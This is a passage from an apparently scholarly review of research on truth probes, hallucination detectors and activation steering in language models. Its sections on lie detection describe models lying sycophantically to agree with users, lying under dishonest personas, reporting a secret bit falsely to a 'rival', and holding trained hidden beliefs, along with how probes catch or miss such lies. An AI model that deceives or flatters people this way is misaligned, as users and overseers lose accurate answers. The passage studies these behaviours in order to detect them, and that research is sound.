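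Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric reason why probes trained to detect correct answers on one task can fail on another. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and used another language model to judge the answers. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets, but less well between those and the biology and arithmetic datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When the probes were restricted to a few coordinates, most pairs from different tasks had less than 15 per cent of their coordinates in common.

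The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong. Random vectors in a space this large have cosines close to zero, so vectors with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 are substantially similar. The transfer tests are better evidence. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and neither a weighted sum of the six separate probes nor a more flexible classifier matched the directly trained probe.

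When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it did only slightly worse on each than a specialised probe. Adding the seven specialised probes together worked about as well, so the joint probe may not have found a general truth direction. Suppose true and false statements about geography lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those about arithmetic at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The geography probe (1, 0) gives every arithmetic statement a score of zero, but the sum of the geography and arithmetic probes, (1, 1), classifies all the statements correctly. A joint probe can therefore succeed on every domain it was trained on without finding anything those domains share.

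### From simple statements to questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that poor transfer is due more to the model than to the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient because 0.5 is chance. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

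They then trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative and negated statements. The probes transferred to statements joined by "and". They also transferred to statements joined by "or", though less well on some topics. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Putting wrongly answered examples in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes seemed to respond to the final answer rather than to the truth of the surrounding text.

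One of these tests used the model's own answers. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question in a set, and 55.3 per cent of the answers were right. The probe classed 80.3 per cent of the answers as true, and 64.1 per cent of those were right. These figures imply that the probe removed about 35 per cent of the wrong answers and about 7 per cent of the right ones. What it learned from simple supplied statements therefore helped it detect errors in generated answers, though it missed most of them.

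### The truthfulness spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both sides are partly right because a model's representation space contains directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these, so how well it transfers to other domains can't rule out either general or specific directions.

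The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

They also tested two unusual kinds of lying. The first was sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. They recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, which happened 8.5 per cent of the time. They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question and biography, but with a user who favoured the model's original answer. In the second test, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke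 the instruction and counted as the lie. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on both kinds, close to chance, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

Ying and colleagues take the joint probe as evidence that general directions exist. But every domain it was tested on was also a training domain, so, as the geography and arithmetic example shows, it could work without any feature that the domains share. They themselves suggest that the general direction might be a sum of specific ones. The good transfer among the five kinds of truth is stronger evidence of something shared, because those probes were tested on domains they hadn't been trained on. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and others, in which training on more than 40 varied datasets gave much better transfer to new tasks than training on one. Azizian and colleagues'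 six training tasks may have been too few for good transfer.

### Comparing directions by the scores they give

Many of the probes that transferred well had ordinary cosines near zero. The probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical statements, for example. To explain this, Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine between two probes *w*_A and *w*_B with a Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A × *w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)

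Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, with both classes pooled. It gives more weight to directions along which the states vary more. Suppose the states have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the states vary much less in the coordinate on which the probes disagree than in the one on which they agree.

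Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine between two probes predicted the AUROC of transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the test domain, so its scores nearly reproduce the true and false labels. The correlation therefore nearly measures how well the other probe's scores match the labels, which AUROC also measures. R² was also at least 0.95 in simulations with five artificial distributions unrelated to truth. The measure can't predict transfer to a new domain until someone has trained a probe there.

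It is still the better way to compare probes because, unlike the ordinary cosine, it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Low ordinary cosines, including those that Azizian and colleagues report, are therefore weak evidence for separate truth directions. This doesn't weaken the evidence from the transfer failures they report, which don't depend on any cosine.

### Removing directions one at a time

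Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate directions shared by all domains and directions specific to one. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until they had five directions at right angles to each other. The first direction classified every domain with an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on single domains. Most of these single-domain probes worked well on their own domain and were near chance on others.

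A second method, called LEACE, erases the information a linear probe can use to predict truth in one domain. Probes for the remaining domains stayed accurate in their own domains, but stopped transferring to some domains and not others. If a single direction represented truth in every domain, erasing it for definitional statements should have damaged every domain alike. Ying and colleagues fitted a model to these losses and inferred that most of the shared structure belongs to groups of three to six domains. That inference is less direct than the losses themselves because it assumes that a probe's performance is a sum of contributions from each shared group.

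These experiments show that truth can be read linearly along many directions. They don't show that each direction represents a separate notion of truth, because a domain-specific direction might instead track another property that tends to accompany falsehood in that domain.

Post-training also changes the geometry. In the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical kind) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.59 and 0.62. The Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the probes were more strongly regularised. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and the other kinds of truth may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is correlational, and the separation could equally result from the changed behaviour. Either way,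 a truth direction measured in a base model may not be the right one for the chat model built from it.

### When truth coincides with another property

The test with the dishonest persona separates whether a statement is true from whether the prompt calls for it, two properties that usually coincide. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same problem in a game where the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. When the user is an ally, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained on those cases gets the same labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. When the user is a rival, they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to one.

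In a Gemma model that Jayabahu trained to play the game, a probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for truth when tested on rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of user scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the low score alone does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. But the second probe had more training examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, a model without the game training had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of user again scored 1.000, though only in later layers.

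Separately trained probes can also exaggerate how much a direction changes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen different instructions for deceiving rivals. Probes retrained for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The hidden states shared more of a common direction than the retrained probes suggested. But a fixed probe can also do worse than retrained ones. One trained on the version that stated a bit had an AUROC as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

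### Layers, instructions and harder tasks

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) kept the subject matter simple and varied other conditions. It tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and reported most fully on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC near zero between layers 4 and 10 and did well only in the middle layers.

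The two directions of Bürger and colleagues explain this change. At layer 7, *t*_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and *t*_G for about 10 per cent, which matches the long *t*_P in the table. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, *t*_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a temporary stage of the computation. This suggests another explanation for the differences between models that Bao and colleagues found. They probed each model at a single layer, layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, and probes at a later layer might have transferred better in the smaller models.

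Instructions also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting probes were almost orthogonal to those trained on bare statements, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers. When the researchers removed "Answer:" but kept the question, the directions matched those for bare statements again. The change may therefore come more from reading the model's state just before it replies than from asking about truth.

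*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a milder effect of format. A truth probe trained on plain text worked nearly as well on statements in a chat format as one trained on that format. The direction carried over, but the zero point shifted, so the study compares differences between scores rather than the scores themselves.

Difficulty most clearly limited how well probes generalized. Poulis and colleagues wrote counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". With two cities, a model can check each one without counting, and probes were almost perfect. A probe trained on these two-city statements scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. They also trained and tested probes on lists of intermediate length, and found that performance dropped at three cities and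 hardly fell further at four or five. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could judge these statements correctly. If a model never computes how many of the cities are in Germany, its hidden state doesn't encode whether the statement is true, and the score of 0.82 could come from partial information about the list. In that case, the failure would fit better with the view that the answer was missing, and it would not show that counting has its own truth direction.

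### What is left of a distance from truth

In these tests, no single direction tracked truth at every layer and in every format. Simple statements of fact do seem to share a direction in the middle layers, and it extends to fiction, logic and some question answering. Beyond that, the results fit a family of partly overlapping directions better than a fixed two-dimensional subspace. The evidence for shared directions is weakest for answers that models generate themselves, which matter most to an account of errors. Bao and colleagues found modest transfer to such answers, and Azizian and colleagues found little transfer between dissimilar tasks.

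Even if there were one direction, measuring distance along it would require a fixed zero point and a fixed scale. The detector of Bürger and colleagues adjusts the zero point for negation and multiplies each projection by the square root of the number of tokens, because projections shrink as statements get longer. Without such corrections, two equally false statements could lie at different distances. Azizian and colleagues give an idea of the practical effect. Their probes, applied with a default threshold to tasks left out of training, accepted 34 per cent of wrong answers on average and 69 per cent or more in the worst fifth of cases.

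If truth is represented in a small subspace, an error would be a vector with several components, and a single distance would lose information. With the long *t*_P in the table, changing a true affirmative statement into a false one moves the state by (−2, −4), while the same change to a negated statement moves it by (−2, 4). The two displacements have the same length and the same *t*_G component, but opposite *t*_P components. An account could still define error by the *t*_G component alone if it specified a layer and estimated *t*_G from both affirmative and negated statements.

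If each domain has its own direction of truth, an error's distance from the truth can be compared only with that of other errors in the same domain. The wrong answer "Sydney" could be displaced along a direction for geography and a miscount along one for counting, but neither could be called farther from the truth. The account would then become a set of separate claims, one for each domain. Researchers could test each claim if they fixed the domain and its direction before looking at the errors. If they chose the direction afterwards from a large enough set, they could find one that fits almost any group of errors.

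## Whether the geometry records error or the way the test text was made

Even when the domain and direction are fixed in advance, the direction may track something other than error. The wrong answers in a test set often differ from the right ones in length, style, topic or author, and a detector can score well by using any of these differences. Suppose every right answer in a test is a single word, such as "Canberra", and every wrong one is a sentence, such as "I think the capital is Sydney". Counting words would give an AUROC of 1.0. Hidden states also carry information about length and wording, so a probe could match that score, and the vector between the two groups would look like a direction of error.

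### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can also score well by memorising labels, even arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters for probes that predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For a control task, they drew a random part of speech for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. "Canberra" might always count as a verb, for example. ELMo can't have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define

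selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore poor evidence that it found more grammar in the hidden states.

These figures come from ELMo's first layer. On the second layer, the linear probe's accuracy fell slightly to 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read. A probe in a truth test could similarly memorise which names tend to appear in false statements.

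A control task is a stricter check than shuffling the labels of individual examples, which Lee and colleagues did for the mean shift. After a shuffle, nothing the probe memorises applies to new examples, so even a flexible probe scores at chance on them. In a control task, the same words recur in new examples with the same labels, so a probe can score above chance by memorising them.

Researchers can adapt the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Patching in earlier states works more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B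 and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind selectivity that control accuracy is due entirely to the probe. Its own method scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The difference between ELMo's layers also suggests that control accuracy depends partly on the representation. A more serious limit for research on errors is that a control task detects memorising but not confounds, so a linear probe that measured only answer length could be highly selective.

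### Beliefs and their correlates

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) object in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes meant to read a model's beliefs may be detecting confounds instead. They trained neural-network probes on LLaMA-30B with true and false statements about several subjects, then tested them on a subject left out of training. Accuracy ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. But when they negated the test statements, accuracy fell below 50 per cent in five of six cases. At layer 56, for example, it was 82.1 per cent for scientific facts and 37.3 per cent for their negations.

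They then added the original facts to the training data, along with negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 56.8 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training set but not elsewhere. A flexible probe could also have memorised that statements about the earth orbiting the sun are true, and would then misclassify their negations.

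Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained to predict text might track truth because doing so helps it predict, and that whether it does is an empirical question. They don't claim that language models lack beliefs. A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), proposes four requirements for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence (for instance, between a statement and its negation), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

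Bao and colleagues reply that weaker models, not the probes, cause the failure on negation. Their main evidence is that probes worked on negated statements for more topics in more capable models. The type of probe also made little difference in those models. To check that the probes weren't creating the truth direction, the team replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

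The control with random weights shows that the probes depend on something the model learned in training. But training also teaches a model which statements are common, so the control doesn't separate truth from its correlates. The reply also doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the studies used different layers and the layer affects how well probes handle negation. Levinstein and Herrmann read states from the last nine of LLaMA-30B's 60 layers, whereas Bao and colleagues used earlier layers of other models. Bao and colleagues say that their probes probably measure an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. They also leave open whether the models use the signal, so their evidence bears on the first three requirements but not the fourth.

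von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, test for correlates by constructing examples in which truth and a suspected correlate conflict. In one set, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In another set, the prompt makes false answers more probable than true ones. In a third, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

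| Training data for the probe | Truth against probability | Truth against the character's belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Chat statements plus answers to prompts that demand a falsehood | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of 0.070 means a probe trained on plain statements almost always ranked compliant wrong answers above non-compliant right ones. Its training data contained no examples that separated truth from compliance. The third probe was trained on examples where the two conflict, so its perfect scores are less surprising. But it also worked on role-play, scoring 0.976 even when true and false answers followed the same prompt, such as one telling the model to be a flat-earther.

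This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, since better training data can remove known correlates, but unknown ones may remain. In Gemma 4, another probe nearly passed all three tests but scored only 0.171 on role-play. Cooney (2026) similarly reports in *Did you lie?* that probes that detected prompted lies did much worse on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues also kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly, so their tests concern falsehoods that contradict the model's normal answer. A probe that detects those might still miss ordinary mistakes.

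### Changing one property of an answer at a time

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, examined three statistics that need no trained probe. Two of them start from the matrix of dot products between the hidden states of a text's *m* tokens, which has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_m:

hidden score = (1/*m*) × sum of log λᵢ

matrix entropy = −sum of *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ = λᵢ / (sum of all λ)

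The hidden score and the entropy both increase as the states spread out. Two tokens with states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a hidden score of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. If the second state is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, the hidden score falls to −0.51 and the entropy to 0.33. The third statistic, the attention score, is the average logarithm of the attention that each token pays to itself. All three should be higher for hallucinations.

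The test texts came from a template. For example, the correct response to the prompt "What is 46 × 53?" was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Other prompts asked for the year of a historical event or the number of times a word appeared in a list. Yeats and colleagues then changed one property of the response by altering the number, adding a hedge such as "maybe", pairing the response with a different question, repeating it with conflicting numbers, or cutting it short. They fed these texts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded each statistic's AUROC at its best layer. The table shows the results for the most severe version of each change.

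| Change to the response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all subjects | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedge added, all subjects | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Different question, all subjects | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
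| Repeated with conflicting numbers, all subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut short, all subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

With the subjects combined, every statistic detected a response to the wrong question far better than it detected a wrong number. A test on a mixture of faults could therefore produce a good score even if the statistics detected very few factual errors. The scores near 0.5 may be slightly too high, because choosing the best of 32 layers favours lucky results.

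Yeats and colleagues conclude that different statistics capture different kinds of hallucination, but length is a simpler explanation for the last two rows, where responses were repeated or cut short. Matrix entropy was higher for the longer texts and tended to be lower for the shorter ones, while the other two statistics showed the opposite pattern. This is expected from the formulas. Entropy can't exceed log *m*, so longer texts have a higher ceiling. A token's attention to itself tends to fall when there are more tokens to attend to, and near-copies of a sentence add very small eigenvalues, which lower the hidden score. Repetition might also explain the results for mismatched questions, since a correct response repeats its question word for word and a mismatched one doesn't.

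Combining subjects lowers the AUROC for detecting wrong numbers because the statistics differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose a statistic is 1 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one in history, but 5 and 6 in multiplication. The AUROC is 1.0 within each subject but 0.75 when they are combined, because the wrong history answer has a lower value than the right multiplication answer.

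To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues made six variants of each response by raising and lowering its number by 1, 2 and 5. They subtracted the variants' average score from the original score and divided the result by the variants' spread. For the smallest errors, the AUROC across all subjects rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for attention. This is the study's best evidence that the statistics respond to correctness, because the variants have the same subject and style as the original and nearly the same length. However, researchers supplied all the text, and the study doesn't compare these scores with the probability the model gives each number, which might work just as well.

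### Errors about familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Even when a model writes its own answers, a detector might respond to whether the model has learned about the subject rather than whether the answer is true. To separate these possibilities, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* has LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The answer "Chicago" is wrong, but it draws on a strong association the model has learned between Obama and that city. A wrong city for an obscure person may draw on little that the model has learned about them.

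To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

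| Signal (LLaMA-3-8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which contain no information about the model or its answer, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did. The hidden states gave only a weak signal of associated errors. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

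Consistent with this reading, the average cosine similarity among the final states at layer 25 was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. The paper attributes the higher similarity to the wording of the prompt, which many sentences share and which dominates the final token's state because little information about an obscure subject reaches it. The shared wording could also make hallucinated states cluster as Cherukuri and Varshney predict with their basins, even if no later layers pull the states together.

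The labelling exaggerates the contrast somewhat. By definition, unassociated errors depend less on the subject than the average correct answer does, and a probe may detect this difference. The paper acknowledges that its attention results partly follow from the labels, but disrupting hidden states instead produced the same pattern. An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the overlap isn't complete.

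A detector's score therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test. A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones would score 0.81 on an equal mix and 0.89 on LLaMA's actual errors, 84 per cent of which were unassociated. A benchmark designer could raise the score just by adding obscure subjects, because associated errors made up about 29 per cent of LLaMA's mistakes on the most popular subjects but only about 1 per cent on the least popular.

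### Faulty labels and faulty benchmarks

Tests on generated answers need someone or something to decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common shortcut, which treats an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. It then combines precision (the shared fraction of the answer) and recall (the shared fraction of the reference):

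score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6. Its score is 0.29, so this rule would label it a hallucination. A detector that responds to length would then appear to detect errors. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which added no false content, raised the measured AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964.

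Human annotators checked 200 answers and agreed much more closely with labels from GPT-4o-mini than with ROUGE-L. Switching to GPT-4o-mini's labels lowered the AUROC of perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on the same dataset. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9 per cent, but the drop is 31 per cent when divided by the original score instead of the lower one.

Two of the detectors it tested are geometric. Eigenscore measures how widely a model's hidden states spread over repeated answers, and eRank estimates how many dimensions the states occupy. Their correlations with answer length were between 0.76 and 0.89. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers and the prompt included worked examples, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for Eigenscore. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, so length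 isn't purely an artefact here, but a geometric detector should outperform answer length before its success is attributed to geometry.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. On HaluEval, a measure of word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer had an AUROC of 0.98. This overstates how well wording alone can identify false answers, because a detector in ordinary use has no reference answer to compare with. More informatively, one of the paper's probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers the model generated itself.

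The probe used differences between the hidden states of upper layers, so its results are also relevant to accounts that treat errors as paths. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, it averaged 0.879 across 12 models. A probe that used the states themselves averaged 0.883, so using differences did not improve the score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat these high scores as genuine detection in freely generated text. But they report a single split of 250 right and 250 wrong answers for the whole dataset, so the 12 models probably didn't write the answers. The paper also gives conflicting scores for the word-overlap baseline on HaluBench, 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another.

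### Checks for a correlational claim

A correlation between geometry and error supports a displacement account only if simpler explanations fail. Testing a model on its own answers rules out differences between authors, and matching answers for length and style rules out many differences in wording. Training a probe on randomised labels, or on a model with randomised weights, shows whether it can succeed without a real signal. Comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the surface text shows what the hidden states add. Near-perfect probe scores in the first layers suggest a cue in the wording.

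| Check | Passed | Failed, or passed in part |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | Liu and colleagues' boundary distance; Ricco and colleagues' answer clusters; Adversarial Concept Search | The mean shift failed; Bao and colleagues' truth direction detected some errors |
| Matched length and style | Liang and colleagues' artificial facts | The mean shift passed for length only; Marín's encoder methods did worse on human-written falsehoods of matched length than on HaluEval |
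| Randomised labels or weights | The mean shift; Bao and colleagues' truth direction; Ruscio and Thompson's probe for right answers | |
| Surface-text baseline | The correctness probe in Llama 3.2 3B, which beat predictions from the prompt | Akarlar's probe got most of its correlation from layer 0 |
| No near-perfect scores in the first layers | | Cherukuri and Varshney's basins; truth probes trained only on affirmative statements |

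Not every check applies to every account. Marín's sentence encoder receives only the finished text, so a surface-text baseline would be another version of the same method. His rotation study still lacks the random-token control, and Damirchi and colleagues' classifier has not yet been tested on a model's own answers.

Liang and colleagues have the best-controlled evidence for a displacement account, but their results may arise because the model is not recalling a stored fact, which also explains the high scores on unassociated errors.

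## Whether moving the internal state repairs the error

If a displacement of the internal state causes an error rather than just accompanying it, moving the state back should restore the right answer. Researchers have tried this on several kinds of error, with very different results.

### The arithmetic of steering

The most common form of steering replaces the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer with

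*h* + α*v*

where *v* is a fixed vector and α sets the strength. Just before the unembedding, this changes each token's logit by α times the dot product of *v* with that token's vector. At earlier layers, the remaining blocks process the altered state, so the effect on the logits is hard to calculate in advance. Another method changes only the part of the state that lies along *v*, which must have length one:

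*h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*

With α = 1 this erases that part, and with α = 2 it reverses its sign.

Adding a fixed vector can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In the earlier Canberra example, adding (1.5, 0) to the state (0.5, 1) corrected the answer to "Canberra". Suppose the question is instead which Australian city is the largest, and the state (1, 2) correctly gives "Sydney". Adding the same vector moves the state to (2.5, 2) and changes the answer to "Canberra". Near the output, a fixed vector favours particular tokens, whatever the question. To favour correct answers in general, the vector has to be added early enough for later layers to turn it into support for "Canberra" on the first question and "Sydney" on the second.

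The effect on accuracy therefore depends on two rates:

change in accuracy = share wrong × repair rate − share right × break rate

If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, repairing a fifth of its errors raises its accuracy by 6 percentage points. Making about 9 per cent of its correct answers wrong cancels that gain.

### Inference-Time Intervention

The best-known early success is by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They ran LLaMA-7B on questions from TruthfulQA followed by true or false answers, and trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head. Many heads gave results near chance, but the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy. They selected the 48 best heads and added this vector to the output of each as the model wrote its answers:

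α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false state to the average true one, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. The intervention adds the same vector for every token and every question.

The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could avoid all falsehoods by always replying "I have no comment". The table gives percentages before and after the intervention. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

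| Model | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Random directions raised LLaMA's main score only to 31.2, so the choice of direction mattered. The probes' weights raised it to 34.8, much less than the difference between averages did, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's findings. The same directions also helped on three other benchmarks without any adjustment. On MMLU, for example, accuracy rose from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent.

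The gains were much smaller on multiple-choice questions, which test whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Part of the improvement in written answers may therefore come from greater caution. Stronger pushes made "I have no comment" more frequent and, judging by the figures for Vicuna, its share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. Marín observes that the true answers in TruthfulQA are more cautious than the false ones. This may explain the effect, since a direction computed from those answers would include caution.

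Li and colleagues introduced the method to close a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and of the generated answers. They took this gap as a sign that the model had information it did not express. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a probe that guesses between true and false is right about half the time. The improvement also didn't require access to hidden states. When each method could use only 5 per cent of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt gave a main score of 49.5, steering gave 43.5, and using both gave 51.4.

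Later work has mostly tried to limit the damage to good answers. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) notes that pushing every answer equally can make right answers wrong, and reports better results from adjusting the strength for each answer. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses feedback to control the push, which raised Llama-3-8B's combined TruthfulQA score by about 17 per cent while keeping more than 96 per cent of answers informative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) found that one of its two methods often improved truthfulness while greatly reducing general knowledge and fluency, and that the other largely preserved both.

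Success on a few models may not carry over to others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement.

### Medical questions that models usually get right

The most detailed negative result comes from Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six answers to a question were right, Liu labelled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". Over 99 per cent of all wrong answers were that long, so the label doesn't show that long reasoning caused the error. In effect, it picks out mistakes on questions that the model usually gets right. These mistakes made up 31 per cent of the wrong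 answers. A displacement account should do well here, because the model can reach a right answer from the same question.

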